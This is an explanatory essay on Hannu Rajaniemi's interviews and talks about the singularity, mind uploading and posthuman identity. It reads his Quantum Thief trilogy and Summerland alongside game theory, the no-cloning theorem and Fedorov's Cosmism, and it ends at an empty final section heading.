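# Hannu Rajaniemi's public statements on the singularity, mind uploading and the future of AI

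## Rajaniemi's background and views on the singularity

Hannu Rajaniemi (born 1978) is a Finnish-born science fiction novelist and biotechnology entrepreneur with a doctorate in mathematical physics. He grew up in Ylivieska, where the local library named him Customer of the Year in 1986 for borrowing every science book it had (Finland Abroad, *Hannu Rajaniemi aims at world domination*, embassy profile, October 2010). At eight, he sent the European Space Agency a design for a fusion-powered spaceship and got a polite thank-you note (Bio Summit, *Hannu Rajaniemi*, conference biography). He studied mathematics at Oulu and Cambridge and did his national service as a research scientist with the Finnish Defence Forces (Lifeboat Foundation, *Dr. Hannu Rajaniemi*). He received his doctorate in 2006 (University of Edinburgh, *A novel quantum breakthrough*) for work in string theory, which treats particles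 as vibrations of tiny strings. He told the science fiction trade magazine Locus that he and a friend, Sam Halliday, realised during their doctorates that they didn't want to do string theory. They started ThinkTank Maths, which solved industrial mathematics problems for clients such as Motorola, the BBC and the UK Ministry of Defence.

Rajaniemi began writing seriously in 2002, according to SciFiNow's November 2010 interview *Hannu Rajaniemi*. He belonged to Writers' Bloc, an Edinburgh group that was often harshly critical and whose members included the novelists Charles Stross and Alan Campbell. In 2008 the publisher Gollancz bought three novels from him on the basis of one 24-page chapter. These became the trilogy about the thief Jean le Flambeur: *The Quantum Thief* (2010), *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014). Stross, by then well established, wrote of the first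 book that its author was "better at this stuff than I am", a line Slaughter reprints at the fan news site File 770. Rajaniemi has since published two more novels, *Summerland* (2018) and *Darkome* (2024). He is also a graduate of Singularity University, a Californian teaching organisation co-founded by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 2013 he co-founded the biotechnology company HelixNano. Red Queen Bio, which works on defences against AI-enabled biological weapons, later grew out of it.

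### The terms and the trilogy's setting

Futurists use *singularity* for a supposed point at which technology, above all machine intelligence, advances so fast that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted it for 2045, and he still held to that date many years later, according to Fridman in the podcast interview *Ray Kurzweil*. *Mind uploading* means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. A *posthuman* is a being descended from humans but changed so much, in mind or body, that ordinary human limits no longer apply, and *transhumanism* is the movement to use technology to take people past those limits. These ideas are often discussed together, but they are separable, since machines could surpass human understanding even if nobody ever manages to copy a brain.

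The trilogy takes place centuries after the singularity. According to *Book Review* from Orion's Arm, a collaborative science fiction project, people perfect uploading in the mid-to-late twenty-first century, and the singularity hits the Solar System shortly afterwards. The Sobornost (Russian for spiritual community) rules the inner Solar System through billions of copied minds called gogols. Its rivals, the zoku, descend from online gaming clans and hold Saturn and the outer system. Earth is a backwater full of rogue nanotechnology. Much of the first book happens in the Oubliette, a Martian city that vast mechanical legs carry across the Hellas Basin (Deighton, 2012, *The Quantum Thief by Hannu Rajaniemi*). Le Flambeur, who has lost his memory, escapes from prison and goes there to recover it. In *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, the essayist Gwern writes that the powers are fighting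 over a remnant of the old singularity that would let its owner rewrite the laws of physics.

### The record of interviews and talks

Rajaniemi's public remarks mostly coincided with his publications and, later, his companies. The embassy profile and the SciFiNow interview date from autumn 2010, when *The Quantum Thief* came out. In 2012, Jewell interviewed him about *The Fractal Prince* for the magazine SFX (*Author Interview*). Two longer interviews followed in 2014, after the last volume came out. *Sci-Fi Author Hannu Rajaniemi on his Quantum Thief Trilogy* (Danaylov, 2014) introduces the first, a recorded conversation of more than 90 minutes with Nikola Danaylov, who runs the Singularity Weblog and its podcast. It was published on 31 August, and the Locus interview followed in November.

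*Summerland* led to a Clarkesworld interview, *Spies, Radios, and the Afterlife* (Urie, 2018), and a public talk that July. Most of the later record is podcasts. *Hannu Rajaniemi on Science Fiction* (Bennett and Tivy, 2019) still presented him as a novelist. When he appeared on the Foresight Institute's podcast Existential Hope, in June 2024 according to the institute's *Hannu Rajaniemi*, the announced topics were gene editing, biohacking and how to govern them. Metacast's long interview of 27 May 2026 is titled *The Startup Trying to Save Us From AI Bioweapons* (2026). His statements on the singularity itself therefore come mainly from 2010 to 2018, when he was usually talking about a novel.

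These documents also differ in how much of the wording is Rajaniemi's. Locus prints his answers at length in the first person, without the questions. SciFiNow alternates between quotations and the interviewer's summary. The event listings are promotional copy, which an organiser may have written. These differences matter because two of the most quotable ideas about the future that could be credited to Rajaniemi come from an interviewer's summary and an event listing.

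### What fiction can say about the future

In 2010 Rajaniemi told SciFiNow that it had become hard for a science fiction writer to be a futurist in the way Arthur C. Clarke perhaps was, because "the horizon of technological change is so close". Clarke had described communications satellites in 1945, well before anyone launched one. Rajaniemi thought the techniques of the craft were still valid.

That is nearly a singularity on a smaller scale. The faster things change, the less far ahead anyone can see, and in a singularity that distance shrinks to almost nothing. Rajaniemi was talking about the present and did not draw the connection himself, but science fiction writers have long known the difficulty. Gwern recalls the editor John Campbell turning down a story that Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of the singularity, wanted to write about a human of greatly raised intelligence: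 "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later got round the problem by inventing physics that rules out superhuman minds in some regions of space. On Gwern's reading, Rajaniemi instead made inhuman superintelligence (the trilogy's "dragons") so dangerous that every faction agrees to ban it, which leaves characters with human-like minds that a reader can follow.

If Gwern is right, that is a reason to be cautious about reading the trilogy as a prediction. In its Solar System, copied human minds hold power and artificial ones are locked away, possibly because a novel needs people in it. A choice made for that reason is little evidence about which outcome is likely.

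The SciFiNow interviewer summarises Rajaniemi as saying that science fiction works like a funhouse mirror, magnifying present trends to an extreme or following them to their logical conclusion, though the image may be the interviewer's. Rajaniemi gives an example in his own words. He started from the fact that people now generate enormous amounts of data which others can collect and misuse, and he asked, "could there be a society where privacy was the centrepiece of technological design?" The Oubliette is his answer. He could exaggerate this feature of life in 2010 without thinking such a city probable.

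In 2012 he described a similar discipline when speaking to Jewell. He does not count himself a "hard, hard" science fiction writer who never takes liberties with reality, but he thinks authors should stay true to their initial assumptions, even when that is painful, because this is what puts the science in science fiction. His books therefore explore what would follow if certain assumptions were true, such as who would own copies of minds and what a thief would steal if minds could be copied. An author can work that out rigorously without holding any view on whether minds will ever be copied.

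In the 2014 Locus interview, Rajaniemi said he had always wanted to write a story set after the collapse of civilisation, but disliked most such stories. He named *The Road* and *The Parable of the Sower*, and complained that so many of these stories have feral children roasting body parts by the roadside within a few chapters. He called the approach "a betrayal of the reality of the world". His model was *Engine Summer*, a far-future novel he had read as a child and remembered for its lightness, even though its narrator lives among the remnants of the modern world.

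Rajaniemi's word "betrayal" implies that invented futures should be faithful to something, which he said was what human beings can do. This is a claim about how people behave under pressure. It fits with something else he told Locus, that one seed of the trilogy was *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's book on how certain altruistic strategies gain an advantage in a repeated game where each player is tempted to cheat. Still, it is one novelist's taste in disaster stories, and he offered no evidence from real disasters. The writers he criticised could reply that they were magnifying something real, as the SciFiNow interview describes.

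Rajaniemi's remarks support reading the novels as worked examples, where a reader can ask whether the consequences follow from the premises and whether the characters behave as people would. They don't support reading the novels as forecasts of what will probably happen and when, and in the 2010 interview he comes close to disowning that ambition. The mid-to-late twenty-first-century date for uploading is a premise, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a rival estimate to Kurzweil's 2045.

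### Rajaniemi on the singularity and transhumanism

Rajaniemi discussed the singularity directly in an August 2014 interview with Danaylov. Danaylov's written introduction lists his guest's "take on transhumanism and the technological singularity" last among many topics, including the Higgs boson, free will and the value of "constraints and suffering" for creativity. The introduction quotes none of Rajaniemi's answers, so it doesn't show whether he expected a singularity.

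Rajaniemi's biography doesn't settle whether he expects a singularity either. Danaylov calls him a fellow alumnus of Singularity University, but he was starting a technology company, which would be an obvious reason to attend whatever he believed. Gwern goes further and describes the trilogy as a concentrate of the transhumanist mood of around 2010, full of ideas that might come up late at night after a Singularity University conference. That may well be a fair description of the books, but it is a reader's inference about where the material came from, and Rajaniemi could have used the movement's ideas without sharing its expectations.

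Rajaniemi told Locus that around the time he first moved to Edinburgh there was a period "when I was interested in these post-singularity, posthuman ideas", but he claimed no more than interest.

He was more forthcoming about what posthuman life might be like, and he tends to start from things people already do. Kurzweil, by contrast, imagines a sharp break. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects the twenty-first century to bring something like 20,000 years of progress, after which our society will be as distant a memory as the Ice Age is to us. Rajaniemi told Locus that Arsène Lupin, the gentleman thief of Maurice Leblanc's early twentieth-century stories, is in a way a posthuman, because he keeps discarding one identity for another. The trilogy explores what such changes would be like for someone who could also edit memories. Rajaniemi wondered to Jewell whether stories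 would survive in a posthuman future, perhaps as a currency or as a tool for invading heads, and he described the zoku as a posthuman culture built around games. His posthumans still disguise themselves, tell stories and play, but with far better technology. This makes them easier to write about, which could be enough to explain his approach, so it doesn't show that he rejects the idea of a sharp break. He gave no dates or probabilities in any of these remarks.

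### "The Spirit Singularity" and *Summerland*

The word "singularity" appears again four years later in the title of *The Spirit Singularity* (2018), a talk Rajaniemi gave on 10 July at the Long Now Foundation's San Francisco venue about late Victorian attempts to map the afterlife. The foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, advertised a tour of "aetheric knots", sewing machines supposedly powered by spirits, and a theory of Lenin's tomb in four dimensions. It asked what such Victorian preoccupations reveal about "today's fascination with intelligent machines and immortality". SF Station promised in its listing, *Hannu Rajaniemi at The Interval* (2018), that the audience would learn what the inventions tell us about "our current obsession". Both texts are publicity, and they show that the talk compared the two periods but not whether Rajaniemi meant to mock the modern hopes, defend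 the Victorian ones, or neither.

In 2014 Rajaniemi told Locus about the history behind the novel he was writing, in a genre he called "ectopunk". He said spiritualism, the movement that claimed contact with the dead, was more than a pseudo-religion, because it was part of how nineteenth-century scientists thought and it interacted with Darwin's theory of evolution. By his account, mathematicians also took it up and speculated about the fourth dimension, the afterlife and the ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time believed carried light. His point seems to be that capable people reasoned from the best science they had and concluded that there was life after death.

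In the modern period, *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's promise that anyone alive after the singularity will "live as long as we want". In both periods, people with technical training extrapolate a long way from a recent run of real discoveries and conclude that they can escape death, as religion used to promise. This resemblance is a fair reason to double-check the reasoning, since people are bad at scrutinizing arguments that they needn't die.

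It is not a reason to think the conclusion false, however, and the two cases differ. The spiritualists said that the afterlife already existed and that they were in touch with it, so a sceptic could attend a séance and look for the trick. Advocates of uploading say only that somebody could build such a thing, which nobody can refute by inspecting what exists now. The ether also turned out not to exist, whereas brains and computers do, and the doubts are about whether anyone could copy a brain into a computer and whether the result would be the same person. The comparison is weakest for AI, the other half of the foundation's phrase. Spirits never ran a sewing machine, but machines do perform tasks that once took human intelligence, and anyone can check the output, so a person could accept the parallel for immortality and reject it for AI.

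*Summerland* turns the comparison into a story. In its world, the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi tunes his wireless to frequencies that let him talk to ghosts (MPR News, 2018), and by the late 1930s Britain has colonised part of the afterlife. *Amy Goldschlager Reviews Summerland Audiobook by Hannu Rajaniemi* (Goldschlager, 2019) describes a Soviet supercomputer built from a hive mind of the dead and controlled by Lenin's spirit. Boing Boing called the Soviet mind an uploaded group intelligence. Wolfe (2018), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Summerland by Hannu Rajaniemi*, found the "soul-stones" that carry people's memories into the afterlife not very different from the trilogy's gogols. He judged that Rajaniemi had replaced posthuman vocabulary with spiritualist vocabulary but worked out the details in much the same way.

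The likeness supports the idea that uploading and the Victorian afterlife serve the same purpose in a story, and perhaps in people's hopes. But Rajaniemi designed both, and the reviewer at Strange Horizons thought the rules of *Summerland* owed more to cyberpunk than to spiritualism, so he created some of the resemblance himself. The novel is more persuasive about who controls access to an afterlife, a point that doesn't depend on history. The same reviewer observes that its British afterlife admits people who have been good citizens of the state. Once survival after death depends on equipment, whoever runs the equipment can set the terms of entry, whether for ghosts or for uploaded minds on a server.

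## Uploaded minds, copying and personal identity

Arsène Lupin, the model for Jean le Flambeur, is always changing but always remains Arsène Lupin. Rajaniemi told Locus that Lupin probably uses more than a hundred pseudonyms in Leblanc's books, and at one point disguises himself as the head of the police unit investigating him. Even "Arsène Lupin" is an identity he made up. When one of his schemes hurts people, he tries to redeem himself by joining the French Foreign Legion or giving up crime, but he can never escape the persona.

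Rajaniemi had already described this trap in a 2010 profile, *Hannu Rajaniemi: the science of fiction*, which Gwern quotes. Lupin can break the rules, Rajaniemi said, but he is "imprisoned by some higher order of rules, rules of identity". He said the central theme of the first book, and probably of its sequels, was whether Lupin could change at heart in a future where people really can switch identities or bodies. In August 2012 he told Geek Chocolate, in *Hannu Rajaniemi – novelist and mathematician*, that this had been the "underlying question" of the trilogy. Each volume takes up one part of it. *The Quantum Thief* is about memory, which ties people to their past, and *The Fractal Prince* is about consciousness, their experience of the present. *The Causal Angel* is about games, in which players have some freedom to choose who they are.

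The epigraph to *The Quantum Thief*, which Rajaniemi took from Leblanc, expresses nearly the opposite fear, that you may "cease to know yourself amid all these changes". A master of disguise can have both problems, because a new name and face can confuse him about who he is without changing what he wants. Rajaniemi described a mild version of this confusion in himself when he told Finland Abroad that he feels like a different person in English and in Finnish, and that the Finnish translation of his first novel read as if "my English self's Finnish double" had written it.

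### The Dilemma Prison

The trilogy opens in a prison designed to change people like Lupin. Rajaniemi told Locus that he got the idea from Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*. He imagined a posthuman prison running an enormous simulated prisoner's dilemma, in which the inmates would "evolve towards becoming altruistic cooperators" over many repetitions. The publisher's blurb, reproduced on Worlds Without End, calls the jailers the "Axelrod Archons".

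In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod used the payoffs that *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) calls conventional. Both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

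Repeating the game changes this, because players can respond to what happened earlier. The best-known way to do so is tit-for-tat. As Axelrod (2000) defines it, a tit-for-tat player opens by cooperating and from then on copies the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat players and constant defectors get these scores:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |
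| Defector against defector | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat against defector | 9 | 14 |

In the mixed pair, the defector wins the first round 5 to 0, and then both defect nine times for 1 point each. Rapoport and colleagues point out that a tit-for-tat player can never outscore an opponent in a match. Suppose there are five players of each kind and everyone plays everyone else once. Each tit-for-tat player meets four others like it and five defectors, and scores 4 × 30 + 5 × 9 = 165. Each defector scores 4 × 10 + 5 × 14 = 110. The defectors beat every tit-for-tat player they meet but still finish far behind, because they score so little against each other.

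In the novel, these scores decide who survives. In its first chapter, which Reactor's *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (2011) reprints, prisoners in a grid of glass cells play against their neighbours with guns, and shooting counts as defecting. If a prisoner has outscored his neighbours by the end of a round, copies of him replace and erase them. The Archons also alter a prisoner's brain a little each time he comes back from being shot. These rules resemble the evolutionary versions of the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, where players with higher payoffs reproduce more rapidly. In another variant the prisoners are soldiers in opposing trenches, probably a nod to Axelrod (1984), which has a chapter on the live-and-let-live system of the First World War.

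The arithmetic supports part of Rajaniemi's premise. If scores determine who gets copied, tit-for-tat players can take over a population that began as half defectors. They can also outscore defectors when they start as a minority. In a group of ten, two tit-for-tat players score 102 each and the eight defectors score 98 each. A single tit-for-tat player would lose, 81 to 94, because it would have nobody to cooperate with.

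The calculation is much weaker support for the idea that such a prison could reform anyone, because no defector in it ever becomes a cooperator. Cooperation spreads when copies of cooperators replace the defectors in their cells, which for the defectors amounts to execution. The Archons' changes to the prisoners' brains could alter an individual, but then the rewiring would reform the prisoner, and the game would only select which rewired prisoners to keep.

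The game also rewards behaviour, whatever the motive. Axelrod writes that the prospect of meeting again provides a basis for cooperation "even among egoists", so a player who scores 165 may not care about anyone. A prisoner who had only learned that cooperation pays in the Prison would have no reason, once released, to cooperate with people he'd never meet again. Le Flambeur jokes about this when the warrior Mieli breaks him out. He tells her that he is "an evolved altruist now" and can't take part in a crime. When she threatens to throw him out and fetch another copy, he finds that he has kept some selfish impulses.

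Real altruists would do badly there. If the five tit-for-tat players cooperated unconditionally, each would score only 120, and each defector would score 290. The same thing happens if tit-for-tat players can't recognise the defectors, since they then treat every round as a first meeting and cooperate. In a world of copied minds, a familiar face and manner are poor evidence of who somebody is. The novel's monster, the All-Defector, exploits this by always appearing to a prisoner as another copy of himself. Le Flambeur tells it that he cooperates, and realises what it is only a moment before it shoots him.

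Axelrod's results also depend on the set-up. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that tit-for-tat won both of his computer tournaments, the first against 13 other entries and the second in a field of 63. When Knight and colleagues reran the second one 25,000 times, tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. They also found that the original field had been especially favourable to it, and that several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents and when moves sometimes went wrong. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to recalculate the result for every way of splitting the entries into three preliminary groups followed by a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of those contests. Evolution in the Prison would favour whatever did well against the current inmates, which might not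 be something the Archons would want to release.

### Quantum information and what a thief could steal

Rajaniemi told Locus that he had wondered what a gentleman thief would steal in a society without scarcity. If people can make anything they want and duplicate any file, taking a copy deprives the owner of nothing. He found his answer in quantum mechanics, which gave the first book, *The Quantum Thief*, its title.

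The no-cloning theorem states that no physical process can turn one copy of an arbitrary, unknown quantum state into two perfect copies. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in either of two states that a measurement can tell apart, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, or in a combination of them, such as (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The proof uses only the fact that quantum processes are linear, so what happens to a combination follows from what happens to its parts.

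Suppose a machine could copy both basic states onto a blank qubit:

|0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

By linearity, the same machine must turn the combination into

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

But two real copies of the combination would be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 × (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2

These are different states, so a machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly fails on their combination, and no machine can copy every state.

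Rajaniemi put it more loosely to Locus, saying that a quantum state "can never be perfectly duplicated" and that anyone who tries ends up destroying it. "Never" is too strong, because the theorem applies to states that the copier doesn't know, and someone who knows a state can prepare as many more of them as they like. The destruction he describes isn't part of the theorem either. Attempts to copy an unknown state generally disturb it, but some disturb it only slightly and produce imperfect copies. His conclusion still holds. An owner can have a quantum state that nobody else can duplicate, and because the state can still be moved, a thief who takes it leaves the owner without it.

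The zoku came from the same idea. Rajaniemi said that their scarce resource is shared entanglement, a link between quantum systems that means they can't be described separately. Some readers have accused him of letting the zoku use entanglement to send messages faster than light, which is physically impossible. Gwern replies that the zoku use it only to coordinate, for example in secret auctions or in games where the players can't talk.

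In a standard example, two separated players each receive a random bit and must answer with a bit of their own. They win by giving different answers if both received a 1, and the same answer otherwise. Without entanglement they can win at most 75% of the time, for instance by always answering 0. With entanglement they can win about 85% of the time, although neither learns anything about what the other received. A civilisation descended from gaming clans might well value entanglement for this advantage.

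The no-cloning theorem would not protect an uploaded mind stored as ordinary data. A computer file consists of zeros and ones that a machine can tell apart, and the machine in the proof can copy such states. The theorem would help only if something essential to the person existed as an unknown quantum state. According to Gwern, one of the trilogy's two great powers, the zoku, defines a person partly by quantum states that nobody can copy, while the other, the Sobornost, rejects quantum technology because it wants minds it can copy and keep forever. Le Flambeur can be copied, since Mieli tells him after the escape that several million of him are still in the Prison.

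### Memory and privacy in the Oubliette

The Oubliette, the Martian city of the first book, treats a person as a single mind that may change bodies but must not be copied. Aleksi Nikula, writing in Finnish in the journal Fafnir (2015), says that copying is a serious crime there and that the citizens regard gogols as dead slaves. Time is the city's currency, and a citizen who runs out of it dies and spends a long period labouring in a machine body, as one of the Quiet, before returning to human form.

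It also depends on two inventions for managing memory. The exomemory records everything that happens in the city, including what people sense and think. The gevulot is a privacy system that controls who can access which parts of the record. When two citizens meet, they agree what each may know about the other and what each may remember afterwards. Everyone must show themselves in public squares called agoras, but nowhere else.

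Rajaniemi had practical reasons for building the city this way. He told Geek Chocolate that he wanted to write about crime under ubiquitous surveillance without letting detective work become "glorified Googling", so he created a society in which privacy matters more than solving crimes. He gave a more philosophical account in an undated interview published by the EU-China International Literary Festival, *Consciousness loops can actually inhabit another person's consciousness*. There he said that a big part of *The Quantum Thief* was "an exploration of memory as a definition of identity", and that the city, "in theory", labels fairly explicitly whose memories belong to whom. The interview mentions his upcoming session with the Chinese writer Tang Fei, which the EU Delegation to China's *7th EU-China International Literary Festival Programme* (2022) lists for 22 September 2022.

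Nikula describes the city's privacy as an illusion, because the founders built the exomemory from an old prison's surveillance system and a hidden ruler can still get into everyone's records. *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Hannu Rajaniemi* quotes a character who wants "a place where everyone owns their own minds" and complains that this is impossible while someone is secretly in control. If memory defines who people are, a ruler who can edit it can change who his citizens are, so he doesn't need to spy on them or threaten them. Nikula argues that the city becomes more utopia than dystopia once the ruler falls and the people control the system themselves.

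When Geek Chocolate asked whether our species relies too much on technology, Rajaniemi answered that people passed "the point of no return" with tools long ago, and he expected better-designed ones to complement our natural abilities. He did not conclude that people should keep their memories in their own heads. At the festival he talked about memory palaces, the old technique of memorising things by placing images of them in an imagined building, and said he liked the idea of memory as a place. Strange Horizons notes that the related idea of a memory theatre comes up more than once in the novel.

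At their session, Tang Fei raised the harder question of whether someone who has another person's memories is that person or still themselves (EU-China International Literary Festival, *Intertwining Strands*). Copying makes the question more difficult for anyone who defines identity by memory. At the moment of copying, the original and the copy remember exactly the same life, so memory can't show which is the original. If both are the same person as the one who existed before, they should be the same person as each other, yet one can die while the other lives on.

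### Strange loops and stories that take over a mind

For the second book, Rajaniemi drew on the work of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. As Rajaniemi explained to Jewell in 2012, Hofstadter thinks consciousness is a "strange loop", a structure that refers back to itself, and needn't stay inside one brain. In his view, people who know each other well form pictures of one another. Each picture includes the other person's picture of them, and so on without end, so a version of each person exists in the other's head.

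For *The Fractal Prince*, Rajaniemi went on to suppose that if a version of one person can exist in another's head, it might take over "given a suitable framework". The novel's body thieves work this way, using a story as their weapon. He also borrowed the idea that consciousness is a story people tell themselves, which gives them their sense of continuity from one moment to the next. Scheherazade, who has to keep telling stories to stay alive, was a natural model, and the book nests its tales inside one another as hers do.

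Rajaniemi told Jewell that these were "far-out" ideas, and told Geek Chocolate that the book used a couple of concepts from the philosophy of mind "that I don't necessarily believe in". Ten years later, at the festival, he sounded more committed. He said that stories can embed something in another mind that takes over the brain, and that the powerful ones "do change us in a very real way". The two positions are compatible if he meant that stories can change what people care about, which hardly anybody would dispute. It is much harder to believe that a story could transfer a whole person. Someone may know a friend well enough to predict what the friend would say about a new film, yet lack most of the friend's memories. Anyone who defines identity by memory should therefore expect a story to transfer only a crude version of a body thief.

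### Gwern's reading: wanting the same things

Gwern's review offers a different test of identity, one that a sketch might pass. When people can copy and edit minds, they need a way to know whether the person in front of them is the one they trusted before. Keys and passwords can't prove this, because they can be stolen or extracted. On Gwern's reading of the trilogy, a copy counts as the same person if it wants the same things. The Sobornost's founders each preserve a memory that fixes what they want. Joséphine Pellegrini, for example, keeps her dying wish that her lover, le Flambeur, will someday return to her. The drawback is that the founders can never change, since a copy that wanted something else would no longer be one of them.

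This fits Rajaniemi's account of Lupin well, since Lupin changes everything except what he wants and never escapes himself. Le Flambeur has lost much of his memory when the trilogy begins, but he is still recognisably a thief. This can also explain Rajaniemi's emphasis on memory, because a founder's memory matters for preserving her desire, and she could forget most of the rest of her past.

Rajaniemi praised the review on 13 March 2024. Posting as hannu (2024), he wrote that Gwern "perfectly nails the emotional core of the trilogy" and had found easter eggs he had thought no one would ever find. The review's summary describes that core as the trap of persistent identity and the search for freedom, so it's reasonable to think he agrees with that description. He didn't mention the claim that wants define identity. The closest he came was in a reply to a reader whom the books had prompted to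 think about identity and purpose, which he said was "exactly the point".

The claim has problems as a general theory of identity, because two strangers can want the same thing without being the same person, and people who give up smoking or lose their faith don't usually become somebody else. Gwern avoids some of these problems by presenting it as a practical rule about whom the characters can trust, but even then it works only for certain wants. Copies of a founder who wants to abolish death can cooperate, because if one succeeds, they all get what they want. Copies of Pellegrini who each want le Flambeur for themselves could fight over him, and copies of le Flambeur who each want to be the one who escapes are competitors from the start.

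The zoku are also a difficult case. The Orion's Arm reviewer says they change their minds and identities to suit the situation or on a whim, whereas Gwern thinks their quantum jewels slowly brainwash them into serving the group. Rajaniemi's remarks about games are consistent with both views, since a zoku member might be able to change everything except the wish to keep playing. He told Geek Chocolate that players can choose who they are, but that they quickly become so immersed in the rules that an illegal move in chess is "almost physically difficult" to make.

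Gwern also thinks le Flambeur arranged his own imprisonment, because the Dilemma Prison was the only place where he might become kinder. If wants define a person, a successful Prison would release someone else, and the old le Flambeur would be gone, just like a loser whose cell a copy of the winner had taken over. But if a person can survive a change in what he wants, the same treatment might count as the redemption that Lupin never managed.

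## Where the Sobornost and the dragons came from

The copies of Matjek Chen, one of the Sobornost's Founders, all remember watching a livestream of their father's assassination. According to Gwern, that memory makes them determined to defeat death, which they see as the last enemy. The Sobornost calls its project the Great Common Task, an idea taken from a real philosopher who also thought that children have a duty to bring their dead parents back to life.

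Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, spent most of his career as a librarian at the Rumiantsev Museum in Moscow. *Resurrecting Nikolai Fedorov* (Elhefnawy, 2007) explains that he thought death was the only evil that really counted, and that humanity's job was to conquer it with technology. In his view, making the living immortal would not be enough. People also have duties to their ancestors, so they must bring back everyone who has ever lived. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) calls this "the collective duty of the living to the dead". Dobieszewski notes that Fedorov distinguished *voskresenie*, the resurrection that God brings about for people, from *voskreshenie*, the raising of the dead that God accomplishes through people's own work.

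Fedorov proposed that people use data collected from space to track down the particles that had once belonged to their ancestors, then put the bodies back together. The Earth would be too small for everyone, so some would live on other planets. The whole world would have to devote itself to the project as if to a war, and he thought the Russian Czar was uniquely suited to lead it. He expected war, poverty and disease to disappear along the way, because he thought mortality caused them all.

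These ideas gave rise to the school of thought called Cosmism and impressed some eminent contemporaries. The philosopher Vladimir Solov'ev told Fedorov in an 1881 letter that he accepted the "project" unconditionally, according to Young (2013), in *Russian Thought Lecture 9*. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, later a pioneer of spaceflight theory, was sixteen when he met Fedorov.

### From raising the dead to owning them

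The Sobornost shares Fedorov's aim, but it stores minds as data, so nobody has to hunt for particles. It wants to make sure nothing is ever lost or forgotten again. But whoever holds a mind as data can also copy it and put the copies to work. The blog SelfAwarePatterns observed in May 2015 that just about every piece of Sobornost technology uses legions of gogol slaves, and that existence for much of humanity seems to have been reduced to such slavery.

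John Clute, reviewing the first book for Strange Horizons, took "gogol" as a reference to Nikolai Gogol's novel *Dead Souls*, in which a swindler buys dead serfs who are still counted as living on the tax rolls. Rajaniemi's gogols are also dead people who remain somebody's property. The Sobornost keeps them in huge structures, each ruled by a Founder. These are called guberniyas, the Russian word for the provinces of the Czar's empire.

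Fedorov would presumably have hated this, since he wanted the risen to live as one family. But his reasoning allows it, because if death is the only evil that really counts, a state that never deletes anyone has done all that matters, however its people live. Fedorov could ignore this possibility because he expected the other evils to vanish along with death. The Sobornost is what his project might look like if evils such as slavery outlasted death, and the slaves had no prospect of being freed.

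Four graduates of Moscow's Strelka Institute took Cosmism in a similar direction in a short film. In an interview with Kamau in *COMMON TASK, a cybernetic Russian eutopia*, they describe an alternative Russia whose citizens back up their data every day, hoping that a computer will one day simulate them. They say the system "doesn't care about the individual but about its data". Their film suggests that people who grew up with computers naturally move from Fedorov's ideas to the idea of storing minds, and that this raises an obvious worry about treating people as records.

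In a 2010 interview with Rajaniemi, SciFiNow described the Sobornost as "a Stalinist transhuman upload collective". The phrase is the magazine's, not Rajaniemi's. "Stalinist" suits a dictatorship that runs on forced labour in the name of a glorious future, but it fits the history less well, because Stalin's government suppressed the intellectual climate in which Fedorov's ideas had flourished. It sent Alexander Chizhevsky, a scientist whom the film's makers count among the Cosmists, to a labour camp.

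### How Rajaniemi came across Cosmism

Rajaniemi told Gwern that he had learned of Cosmism from blog posts of the mid-2000s, such as one in which Elhefnawy cited a translated essay on Fedorov by the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev. He also recalled discussing Cosmism and *The Quantum Thief* with Charles Stross, whom he knew from Writers' Bloc. Later he read *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) by the philosopher John Gray. Gwern reports this account in a note to the review of the trilogy.

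The dates mostly fit. Elhefnawy's essay appeared in the online magazine The Space Review in May 2007 and on his blog in October 2008, a little late for the "mid-2000s" but well before the first novel came out. Gray's book came out the year after that novel, so it can have influenced only the sequels. It is about Victorian spiritualists and the Bolsheviks who embalmed Lenin, so it is more likely to have influenced *Summerland* than the Sobornost.

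The essay itself may explain more than Gwern's note does. Elhefnawy compares Fedorov's hopes with Kurzweil's prediction that people will upload themselves into computers and never need to die. He then discusses the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that evolution will end in a vast artificial intelligence running simulations of every sentient being that has ever existed. This short essay therefore contains most of the ideas behind the Sobornost, including the duty to raise the dead, uploading, and a machine that houses everyone, but not the slavery. Rajaniemi could still have combined these ideas himself, and he knew about uploading from elsewhere.

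In Locus in 2014, Rajaniemi named Leblanc, Axelrod and the no-cloning theorem as inspirations for the trilogy, but not Fedorov. He was mainly explaining the thief and the prison, so the omission doesn't contradict what he told Gwern. It does suggest that Cosmism was a smaller influence, and Gwern likewise calls it "only a dash".

### Did transhumanism come from Russia?

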